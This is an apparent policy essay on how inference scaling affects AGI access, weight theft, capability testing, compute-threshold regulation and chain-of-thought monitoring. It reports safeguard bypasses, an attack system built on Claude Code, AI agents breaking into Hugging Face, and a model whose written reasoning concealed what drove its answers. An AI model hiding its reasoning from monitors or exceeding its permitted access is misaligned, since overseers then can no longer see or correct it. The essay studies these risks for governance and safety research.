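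*Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". A week earlier, the company had told Nolan that compute was a constraint across the industry. Both statements could be true, because serving 70 organisations takes little compute compared with serving millions of ordinary users. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.

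By June both obstacles had shrunk. Anthropic had first considered the model too dangerous to release, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), but now had stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra protection, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). The price per token had also fallen by 60% since April. Because both obstacles had shrunk, the June launch doesn't show which had mattered more.

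Later access rules make it easier to tell whether danger or a shortage of chips is the reason for a limit. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also share one underlying model, yet only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. A request should take about as much computation on either, so a shortage of chips can't explain the vetting. Some subscribers also get less of Fable than others, and danger can't be the reason, because a more expensive subscription doesn't make the model safer. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed.

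So the developer restricted who could use the model without its strongest safeguards because of the danger, and limited how much everyone else could use the safeguarded version because of compute constraints. In April, before those safeguards were ready, either the danger or the compute constraints would probably have been enough to prevent a general release.

Mythos Preview is an imperfect stand-in for an expensive AGI. It was expensive because the model was large, which made each token cost more, but an AGI could be expensive because it needs a thousand times as many tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models, but that the company argued it could cost customers less per task.

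A government can also withdraw access to a system after its public release. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations before foreign partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

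### What customers can buy

Ord expects inference scaling to make access less equal even after general release. In his Forethought essay, he quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola. AI was like that for a while, because anyone could get the same assistant for about a dollar a day. OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute.

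A bigger model costs more to run on every request, easy or hard. A developer can instead use extra inference compute only on selected requests, so a customer can pay 1,000 times the usual price for one hard mathematics problem and the usual price for everything else.

Access is already unequal. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, free users can't use Fable, Pro subscribers pay for every use, and subscribers on the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on it.

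Competition seems to have made these terms more generous. Anthropic originally planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions entirely. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* suggests that Anthropic changed its plan because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which offered similar performance at a third of the cost. A company with the only AGI would not face that pressure.

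Selling by the token limits the unfairness somewhat, because if the hospital's laborious system were on sale, even a small hospital could afford $2,500 for one important report. A rich hospital could buy a hundred reports and compare them. People would be unequal in how often they could use the AGI, and the inequality would be worst for those who needed it every day.

The way a developer sets up a model may also keep customers from seeing all it can do. In March 2026 Anthropic cut the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from "high" to "medium" to make responses faster. It later called this the wrong trade-off and reversed it. Two other changes made the product worse that spring, including a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so it is hard to say how much the lower effort contributed. But anyone who judged the model by Claude Code in those weeks would have underrated it.

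Published scores can mislead in the other direction. Most of the scores in Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with its rivals come from the highest effort setting, as does GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index.

### Use inside the company before release

A developer's own staff can use a new system long before customers can. Anthropic released an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, at least five weeks before it announced the model. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, because it worried the model might damage the company's infrastructure.

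Internal models also produced some of the most striking results of late 2026, including Anthropic's 3SUM proof and its cryptography discovery. Outsiders can check these results, but they can't run the models on other problems to see how general the ability is, or test whether the models would have succeeded at ordinary settings.

Ord fears something close to this. If companies use inference compute mainly to train better models, as with iterated distillation and amplification, he thinks they could make their leading systems much more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. Policymakers would be unsure what the best systems could do or whether progress was accelerating. The public couldn't try the systems either, so people would have less chance to adjust their opinions and the eventual release would shock them more. He argues that requiring companies to disclose their systems' current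 abilities and their plans to improve them in the near term would be very valuable.

An AGI that is expensive to run is more likely to stay inside the company that built it. If customers wouldn't pay enough to cover its costs, the company gives up little by keeping it private. A company that kept a cheap AGI private would give up enormous sales. The company might still do so for a few months, and the consequences could be greater, because it could put millions of copies to work on research instead of a few thousand.

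Companies do disclose some information about internal use. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The card gives the date of internal release and Anthropic's judgement that the model could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It also acknowledged finding mistakes late in its testing that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities.

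These admissions are unusually frank, but outsiders read them only after staff had been using the model for weeks. Anthropic has since promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials can then test those models before broad release, though the testing may still come long after internal use begins.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published records of pretraining loss, which are another partial disclosure. But a company could have a much more capable system in-house just by giving a model more inference compute, which would not change its pretraining loss curve.

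### Stolen weights

Anyone who copies a model's parameters, or *weights*, can run the model without paying to train it. In February 2025 Ord argued that inference scaling makes stealing weights less worthwhile. If training compute stays about the same while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold, a thief would save the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model, which would be by far the larger expense at the scale of today's leading models. Ord also estimated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was already falling about fourfold each year.

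OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the sums. The company spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, half on research and training and half on serving customers. Suppose that stealing the weights saves a thief the whole $8 billion of research and training, which is generous, and that each task now takes 100 times as much inference compute.

| How many tasks the thief runs | Cost of running them | Share of the total cost saved by theft |
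|---|---|---|
| As many as OpenAI's customers | $800 billion | 1% |
| A hundredth as many | $8 billion | 50% |
| A ten-thousandth as many | $80 million | 99% |

Stolen weights are nearly worthless to a thief who wants to replace OpenAI but lacks an enormous number of chips, but they are worth almost the full cost of developing the model to one who needs only a few hard tasks done.

Ord's October 2025 version takes account of this. He added "somewhat" to his earlier claim that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights. He also added a warning that some kinds of misuse could become more likely. Some people want high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed to get chemical or biological weapons, and extra inference compute brings more models up to the level they need.

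The weaker claim is better. In AISI's cyber tests, every run with a 50-million-token limit cost less than $60, which would hardly deter a criminal. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have the model without its classifiers, which would make it much closer to Mythos 5. The thief would still have to get around Anthropic's training of its models to refuse dangerous requests.

Stolen weights would at least stay expensive to run for a while. Most of the fall in AI prices comes from new models, and a thief with an old one would benefit mainly from better chips and software. To make the AGI much cheaper to run, the thief would have to distil it into a smaller model, which takes skill and more computation.

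### Open-weight models

Ord applies the same reasoning to open-weight models. If users have to pay for vast amounts of inference, an open-weight model is less attractive to them than an equally capable model that needs little. It also poses less risk of spreading dangerous abilities, except, again, to people who need only a few tasks done.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best private ones, and on how much extra inference makes up for the lag. Ord's rule of thumb puts ten times the inference compute at about five times the pre-training compute (10^0.7). Turning round the formula for years gained, a user can then make up for a lag of L years by multiplying inference compute by

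g^(L ÷ 0.7),

where g is the yearly growth in training compute. The right-hand column of the table allows for better algorithms.

| Lag | Training grows 5× a year | Training grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times the inference | 2.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 5.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 27 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 720 times |

If the open-weight model lags the best private model by six months, someone with a single hard task could match the private model by paying three to five times as much for computation. A company with a million tasks would probably prefer to buy access to the private model. The figures for a two-year lag are much less reliable, because the open-weight model may stop improving before computation is increased that much, or may lack a skill that the task needs.

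Open-weight models probably lag the frontier by months rather than years, though the evidence is indirect. In July 2026 The Decoder described massive price pressure from China on every model below the frontier tier, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. This suggests a short lag but doesn't establish its length.

Anthropic's inquiry into the Amazon report offers a more specific comparison. Kimi K2.7, the successor to an open-weight Chinese model, found the same software flaws that the report says Fable 5 found. It could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them, but so could every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This supports Anthropic's argument that the bypass exposed nothing special, but the task was too easy to measure how far behind Kimi is.

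If open-weight developers matched the first AGI after six months, the effect would depend heavily on the running cost. An AGI that started at ten times human cost would probably still cost more than a person by then, so few people who downloaded the open-weight version could afford to use it for everyday work. If the AGI had worked out of the box, anyone with a modest number of chips could run human-level workers at a profit. No government could then withdraw the system the way the US withdrew Fable 5, because the copies would already be on other people's computers.

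## Testing and regulating a model whose ability depends on how it is run

A government may be unable to withdraw a model after its release, so it helps to find out beforehand what the model can do. Testers usually run the model on a set of tasks and report a score, which depends on how much computation they allow. A model can look harmless in a test that allows little computation and prove far more capable once users give it more or build a better scaffold.

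The table describes an invented model on long tasks that human experts complete 60% of the time.

| Budget per task | Cost per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | $10 | 25% |
| 10 million tokens | $100 | 60% |
| 100 million tokens | $1,000 | 80% |

If the model's ordinary setting uses about 1 million tokens per task, it needs extra compute to reach human level. A tester who uses the ordinary setting, as a customer would, sees a score of 25% and may clear the model for release. Anyone who pays $100 per task can then run it at an expert level that nobody has tested.

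If the ordinary setting instead uses 10 million tokens, the same model is human-level out of the box, and the tester correctly reports 60%. But the model also has a capability overhang above human level, which appears only at $1,000 per task. The developer may have designed its safeguards for a system as good as an expert, even though some users can get a better one.

Clearing a model by mistake is probably worse, because a developer that knows it has an expert-level system will at least take precautions. But an overhang above human level is harder to measure, because testers have no human results to compare with and may struggle to find people who can grade work that programs can't check.

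Either overhang can become accessible to more people without any change to the model. Users find better scaffolds, and AISI points out that budgets too expensive today become affordable as tokens get cheaper.

### How much computation a test needs

McFadyen and colleagues compare a low-budget test to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They recommend reporting performance as a curve over a wide range of budgets. The top of the range shows what a well-resourced group could do with the model, and the bottom shows what someone with little money could do with it.

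A tester can stop raising the budget once the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if, at the end of the tested range, the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. The invented model gained 20 points in its last tenfold step, so its 80% is only a lower bound. AISI's scores for ten models on 71 hacking tasks are also lower bounds, because all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Even a flat curve isn't conclusive, since a timeout or a turn limit can stop a model that would have made more progress.

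Long tasks make such tests expensive. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI's most expensive runs with 50 million tokens cost a little under $60 each. At that rate, a run of one billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and five attempts at each of 100 week-long tasks would cost about $600,000. A large developer or a government institute can afford that, but most independent researchers can't.

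*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gets the whole curve with fewer runs. The tester runs the model once with a large budget, then uses the record of that run to work out whether the model would have succeeded under each lower cap. This is a good method, although a model that knew its budget was small might have worked differently.

AISI is also trying to forecast results at large compute budgets from runs at small ones. Such forecasts can fail, as with the invented model. It gained 35 points between the first two budgets, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts 95% at the third, but the true score is 80%. Forecasts can still work over some range. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes seven models whose scores rose in a straight line of this kind, with no observed plateau. But a tester who uses only small budgets doesn't know where the line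 will bend.

Small inference budgets are still useful for comparing models on equal terms. *CT0* (2026) reports results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with one attempt, at most five steps and no extended thinking. It argues that scores from much larger budgets are legitimate upper bounds for judging risk, but that a Cybench score reported without its budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

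The gap between two models can also depend on the inference budget. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5's score on a hard coding benchmark rose from about 11.5% to 30.9% as its effort setting went from low to maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% throughout. A tester would therefore have seen Fable 5 score about twice as high as GPT-5.5 at low effort and more than five times as high at maximum effort.

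The benefit of spending more on inference may also depend on a task's purpose. *Beyond Success Rate* found that spending more raised scores on Cybench, where models attack, but did not meaningfully improve them on BOTS v1, where models investigate attacks as defenders. If this pattern held generally, low-budget tests would underestimate models' ability to attack more than their ability to defend, but two benchmarks are far too few to establish that it does.

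### Gains that come from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use "model-level governance" to mean rules that depend on what a model can do by itself. This approach relies on the developer finding and fixing dangerous abilities before release. In *Position*, they argue that it works less well as more progress comes from what they call non-model gains, which are improvements that don't come from a better base model.

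| Kind of gain | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation on each task | With a new way of combining attempts, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed on a par with o3-mini |
| Systems gain | Scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use | Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw |
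| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or equipment | A government combines a model with classified data on software flaws or pathogens |

Pre-release tests are less reliable when extra inference compute improves a model, because a user can run it with more compute than the tester did. These gains also narrow the gap between the best private models and open-weight ones, which their developers can't monitor or withdraw. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A malicious user who can get the same help from an open-weight model doesn't need to get past a private model's safeguards.

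Tests are less reliable when better scaffolds can improve a model, because the developer has to find the best scaffold before thousands of outsiders do. A good scaffold can take skill and computation to build, but anyone can copy it once its design is public. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code, which Anthropic had released as a programming tool.

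Asset gains are the hardest to measure, because testers don't have the assets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. But few organisations hold such assets, and most that do are governments, so these gains matter less for a public release.

The laborious system at the hospital combines inference and systems gains. Suppose a third company built the scaffold that writes and checks the drafts. The model's developer could have tested its own model honestly and still not have known that adding such a scaffold would produce AGI.

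Some later gains may be even harder to detect. A model that keeps learning while people use it could gain abilities or lose its safety training after the tests are over. If this kind of learning is the last ability needed for AGI, the model in use a few months after release would differ from the one tested beforehand.

### Testing for a particular user

Goemans and colleagues think it is becoming unrealistic to look for the most a model could ever do. They say developers are moving towards a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The tester would first decide whom to worry about, such as a lone criminal with a weekend and $5,000 or an intelligence agency with a year and a large data centre, and then test the model with matching money, time and skill.

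With $5,000, the criminal could afford five runs of the invented model at its largest budget. A test at 1 million tokens would therefore be much too small to show what even an attacker with this little money could do.

At least one developer had adopted the idea by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which testers should match their effort to the resources of the relevant attackers, using fine-tuning, several agents and any helpful tools. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75% and wanted more detail on the attackers' assumed resources.

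The result depends on that missing detail. A developer that assumes an attacker with $100 will reach a more reassuring conclusion than one that assumes $100,000, and both could say they had followed the standard. The assumption also goes out of date as tokens get cheaper. Goemans and colleagues concede that even this kind of test may miss some of what users will find. They want developers to monitor public benchmarks and code-sharing sites after release, and to retest a model when someone discovers a better way to run it.

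### Rules beyond the model

If tests of the model can't catch everything, regulators could act at other points. Goemans and colleagues describe four such points, as well as general preparation by society.

*System governance* would give duties to companies that build products on other firms' models if those products are much more capable than the models alone. The company behind the hospital's drafting tool would have to test it. Most products built on AI models don't need this oversight, and regulators would have trouble identifying the few that do.

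*Entity governance* covers a company as a whole, including its safety staff, internal committees and decision-making. It might require the company to review any plan to run a model with much more computation than before. *Agent governance* sets limits on what agents may do and gives them identities, so that people can trace an action to its source.

*Cloud governance* would rely on the companies that rent out computation. They could check who their customers are, scan some of what customers run for signs of misuse, or look for unusual surges in inference. Goemans and colleagues see serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles, including customers' privacy.

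Looking for surges would probably work badly against misuse of a single capability. A $60 hacking run would go unnoticed among a cloud company's legitimate customers when OpenAI's top researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Looking for surges might work better for spotting an expensive AGI run at scale. But Ord notes that inference, unlike training, doesn't need one huge data centre. A customer can spread it over many sites and suppliers, which makes customer checks, data centre monitoring and chip export controls less effective.

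Society can also prepare for attacks that get past every rule. Order screening at companies that make DNA, for instance, works against someone who has designed a pathogen with AI, whichever model they used and however much compute they ran it with.

Goemans and colleagues respond to the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve, and that most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They accept that the most capable systems will still need the best models, but reply that more people can do dangerous things as weaker models improve, even if the frontier stays where it is. This is a fair reply, but the objection also has merit. The best models usually gain the most from a large budget, so a well-funded test of a frontier model is still among the most informative things a regulator could ask for.

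The other objection is that these additional rules are premature or impractical, and would spread limited resources too thinly. Goemans and colleagues don't claim that all of them would work now, but argue that governments would have nothing ready if they waited until tests of models had clearly failed. That is a good reason to study the options, but it doesn't show which of them would justify the resources they would need.

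### What developers' system cards report

Developers' own reports from 2026 show some of these ideas in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several versions of the model saved during training, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic used this version because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly.

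One test comes close to what Goemans and colleagues recommend. Anthropic and a partner paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams did slightly better overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the experts' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure.

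This result is informative because the resources are clear: a trained biologist, a skilled user of the model and two working days. It doesn't show what the same people could do in two months, and five teams are too few to show much about the average.

Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests, such as trials with human participants, for models that don't advance the frontier. This makes sense if a weaker model can't do anything that the company hasn't already assessed in a stronger one. Extra inference compute shouldn't usually change that, since users can give it to the stronger model too. But the weaker model may have lighter safeguards, in which case its performance with a lot of inference compute still matters.

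OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without guidance at each step. The classification therefore assesses the model with tools, which is more realistic than assessing it alone.

OpenAI also reports how well Astra's refusals hold up as an attacker makes more attempts to get around them. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. Testing a safeguard against one attempt would therefore be as misleading as testing an ability with a tiny compute budget.

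Some system cards have contained errors about how the model was run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave one test's budget as 1 million tokens, which the company corrected six days later to an unlimited budget. Readers of the first version would have thought a million tokens was enough to get the same result. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to explain that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort, not maximum effort. Testers therefore can't find a model's limit just by choosing the highest setting.

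### Laws that count training compute

Regulators have mostly chosen which models to regulate by the amount of computation used to train them. Such a threshold is easy to state, and a developer knows before a training run whether the model will exceed it. It also exempts the great majority of AI models.

| Rule | Training threshold | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Classes a model as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
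| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, and a revenue test | Requires companies to be open about their safety practices |
| US executive order under President Biden | 10^26 operations | Required companies to report on their models |

President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. The other two rules, California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, still shaped companies' practices in September 2026, when Anthropic said its compliance framework covered both.

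Ord is concerned that inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and ability. A company could keep a model below the threshold of 10^26 training operations and make up the difference by using more compute to run it. He suggests that OpenAI's deep research system may well perform better than a model pre-trained with 10^26 operations, although it falls below the threshold.

In February 2025, in his essay for Forethought, Ord wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm" of governance by training-compute thresholds. By October he had softened this to "potentially undermine". He added that regulators needn't abandon the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still take a lot of compute to train.

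### Could a 10^24 model match a 10^27 one?

Both versions of Ord's argument use the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, well below every threshold in the table, that performs like one trained with 10^27 when given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Whether this is realistic depends on how much extra inference compute it takes to match a given increase in training compute.

| Inference that replaces a tenfold increase in training | Training that the 10^24 model would match |
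|---|---|
| 100 times (low end of the older estimates) | 10^26 |
| 27 times (Ord's rule of thumb) | 6 × 10^26 |
| 25 times (Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate) | 7 × 10^26 |
| 14 times (Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10 times (high end of the older estimates) | 10^28 |

The arithmetic roughly supports Ord. At any of these rates, the model would at least reach the California threshold, and 10^27 is near the middle of the range.

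But the table is right only if the exchange rate holds while inference grows 10,000-fold, and the plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found make this doubtful. In the example, inference has to replace a factor of 1,000 in training, which is at the limit of what Villalobos and Atkinson considered possible. Even that would probably work only on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Ord acknowledges the plateaus but expects companies to keep pushing them to larger budgets. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time. Ruiloba Portilla's data partly support him, because on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. AISI's simulated attacks showed no plateau over the budgets it tried. But these results come mostly from strong models, and a model trained with only 10^24 operations is likely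 to plateau much earlier. The example therefore combines a very large budget with the kind of model least able to use it.

Models just below a threshold are a more realistic problem. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with half the threshold amount of compute needs only about 2.7 times the usual inference compute to match one trained with the full amount. The gains from extra inference are unlikely to level off before that point. A threshold on training compute therefore separates very weak models from very strong ones fairly well, but works poorly for models near the threshold.

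Extra inference compute matters most for the strictest proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for those above 10^22. Ruiloba Portilla, who did his research on a fellowship there, concluded that such thresholds are still workable but should allow for the boost from inference. If extra inference can replace a factor of 100 in training on some tasks, a model trained with the permitted 10^24 operations could match a 10^26 model run at ordinary settings on those tasks. Negotiators who wanted to prevent that would have to set the limit at 10^22.

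### Other ways to decide what to regulate

Regulators could try to count inference compute as well as training compute toward their thresholds. In the Forethought essay, Ord objects that current thresholds aim to regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would regulate dangerous uses of them. A model that a hospital could legally run for five minutes would be restricted if someone else ran it for a week. A government would need to know how every customer was using the model.

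Ord also considers adding a lower threshold. The law would cover models with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training, and models with more than 10^24 if they had been trained to make good use of long reasoning. Ord says this would be less simple. It might also amount to lowering the threshold to 10^24, because developers now train nearly all their leading models to reason at length.

Regulators could instead classify models by what they can do. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already lets the authorities classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. According to Ord, California couldn't switch to such a test under SB 53 as it stands. A capability threshold addresses Ord's example, but it brings back the problems of testing. The invented model scores 25%, 60% or 80% depending on its inference budget, so a law covering models that score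 above 50% would have to specify the budget.

The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the Act, goes some way towards this. Ord notes that it requires them to take inference compute into account. The July 2025 text tells developers to adapt test-time compute, scaffolds and tools so that they don't underestimate a model, and to match what realistic misusers could achieve. This is very close to the standard Goemans and colleagues recommend, but developers must still judge how much a realistic misuser would spend. The Code also requires them to keep monitoring a model after release, which should help catch scaffolds that nobody thought of during testing.

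Another option is to regulate companies. Ord cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for rules covering a frontier developer as a whole, including its research and internal systems. Such rules would apply to a company that reached AGI by running an old model in a new way, even if no training run had crossed a regulatory threshold. SB 53 is already partly such a law, because its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

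Goemans and colleagues point out that rules on companies do little about open-weight models once they are public, or about a scaffold built by dozens of unconnected programmers. They add that licences could protect large companies from new competitors, and that safety procedures can turn into box-ticking. These weaknesses matter less at first for an AGI that is expensive to run, because only a few large companies could afford to run many copies. They would matter much more for an AGI that works out of the box and whose weights anyone can download.

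### Rules for use inside the company

A test before release comes too late if the company has already been using the system for months, as it might well do with an expensive AGI.

A model that had gone through many rounds of amplification and distillation, as AlphaGo Zero did, would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, because inference used to generate training data counts towards the total. But the threshold is still weak because, as Ord points out, it leads to oversight only when the company puts the model on the EU market. A company could avoid that oversight by keeping a much better model to itself or selling it everywhere except Europe.

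California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law doesn't require them to let outsiders test an internal model, and it doesn't specify how much computation their own tests must use. A company could therefore honestly report a low risk after testing its model at ordinary settings, even while its researchers ran the same model with a thousand times as much computation.

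Companies have also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on severe risks, requires safeguards for internal use of a model with Astra's hacking ability. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company began requiring Astra models to pass tests of their behaviour before staff could use them. It then restricted their use at first, before making them more widely available as coding agents, and paused any work that didn't comply.

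These steps are stricter than anything SB 53 requires, but OpenAI can change them at any time. They also apply to the model alone, and one that passed its tests in spring could have different abilities by autumn if it is given a new scaffold or a much larger compute budget. A better rule might require a new assessment whenever a company raises the computation per task well beyond the level it tested, say to ten times as much. The company would already have the necessary records, since it has to decide which projects get its chips.

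## What overseers could see while the system runs

A model can pass every test and still behave badly once deployed, so developers also monitor their systems as they run. How much they can see depends on how the system does the work. To write one report, the hospital's laborious system produces 50 million tokens of drafts, price searches, spreadsheet runs and messages between copies of itself, and an overseer can read any of it. If a system produced the report immediately, overseers could see only the report.

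An AGI that is human-level out of the box would probably fall somewhere in between, because models now reason in writing at their ordinary settings. The quick system's 50,000 tokens might include dozens of pages of reasoning. The amount of text matters less to an overseer than whether it shows what led to the answer.

### Agency from a scaffold or from training

*On the future of language models*, an essay that predates reasoning models, describes three ways a language model can become an agent, meaning a system that makes and carries out plans. It can imitate an agent from its training text, which the essay treats as a minor route. Developers can train it to succeed at tasks, which selects for agency wherever agency helps. They can also build the agency into a scaffold that gives the model a goal, prompts it for a plan and passes each step to another copy of the model.

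Because a scaffolded system plans in ordinary language and people wrote its goals, overseers can read the plans and change the goals. An overseer at the hospital who found an instruction to minimise the purchase price could replace it with one to minimise the cost over ten years. Nobody can do this with a goal that a model picked up in training, and that goal may not be the one the developer intended. The essay calls this kind of agency "scary" and recommends training models to give honest, helpful answers on small steps rather than to succeed at large tasks in the outside world.

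Competition may make that advice hard to follow. AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. Training a whole system for results might therefore produce better agents than any readable scaffold, and those agents might replace English with something more efficient. The essay replies that developers could use computation to search among readable scaffolds, accept some loss of efficiency, or maintain tools that translate the agents' messages. These replies show that readable agents are possible, but not that a company facing competition would choose them.

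Developers have since combined the two approaches by training models with reinforcement learning to complete tasks, then running them in scaffolds. The essay warned about this combination because a system whose goals came from training might have a reason to misrepresent its thoughts in the scaffold's records. The safety of a scaffold now depends on whether what the model writes is good evidence of what it is doing.

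### What written reasoning reveals

In July 2025, about forty researchers from the leading AI companies and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper gives two reasons to expect that reading a model's reasoning would expose misbehaviour: the model has to write its reasoning down on hard tasks, and it tends to do so on easier ones anyway.

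The first reason is the design of the transformer, the neural network behind nearly all leading models. As it produces a token, information moves only upward through a fixed stack of layers, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Models learn to write from human language, so by default people can understand this text.

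If an AGI needs long reasoning to do dangerous work, a monitor can read that reasoning. If it can do the same work in an immediate answer, overseers have to rely on its habit of explaining itself, which more training could change. An AGI that needs extra inference compute is therefore easier to oversee, but only if the compute goes into long reasoning. A system that generated a thousand immediate answers and took the most common one would also use a lot of compute, but it would leave no reasoning to read.

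The looped design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly has is another way to use more computation without writing more text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the worry that a developer could increase the number of loops as soon as competitors forced it to. An AGI built this way could need a great deal of extra inference compute and still be as hard for overseers to read as one that was human-level out of the box.

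Korbak and colleagues did not claim that monitoring would catch everything. A model could leave the harmful part out of its written reasoning, and some dangerous actions need little thought. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore divides the safety case into two parts. The developer first has to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and then that monitors can detect dangerous abilities that do need it. The first part becomes harder to show as models get better at answering without written reasoning.

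### Measurements since 2025

The early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that monitors did far better when they could read the reasoning than when they had only actions and final answers. Most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When its reasoning was long, the gap mostly closed, except in two of the test settings. In one of these, which used health questions, a hint in the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

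OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. Astra's result weakens the reassurance OpenAI had earlier offered in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

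Some results are encouraging. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the argument from necessity still seems to hold for hard tasks. Astra's actions alone also revealed somewhat more than its predecessor's did.

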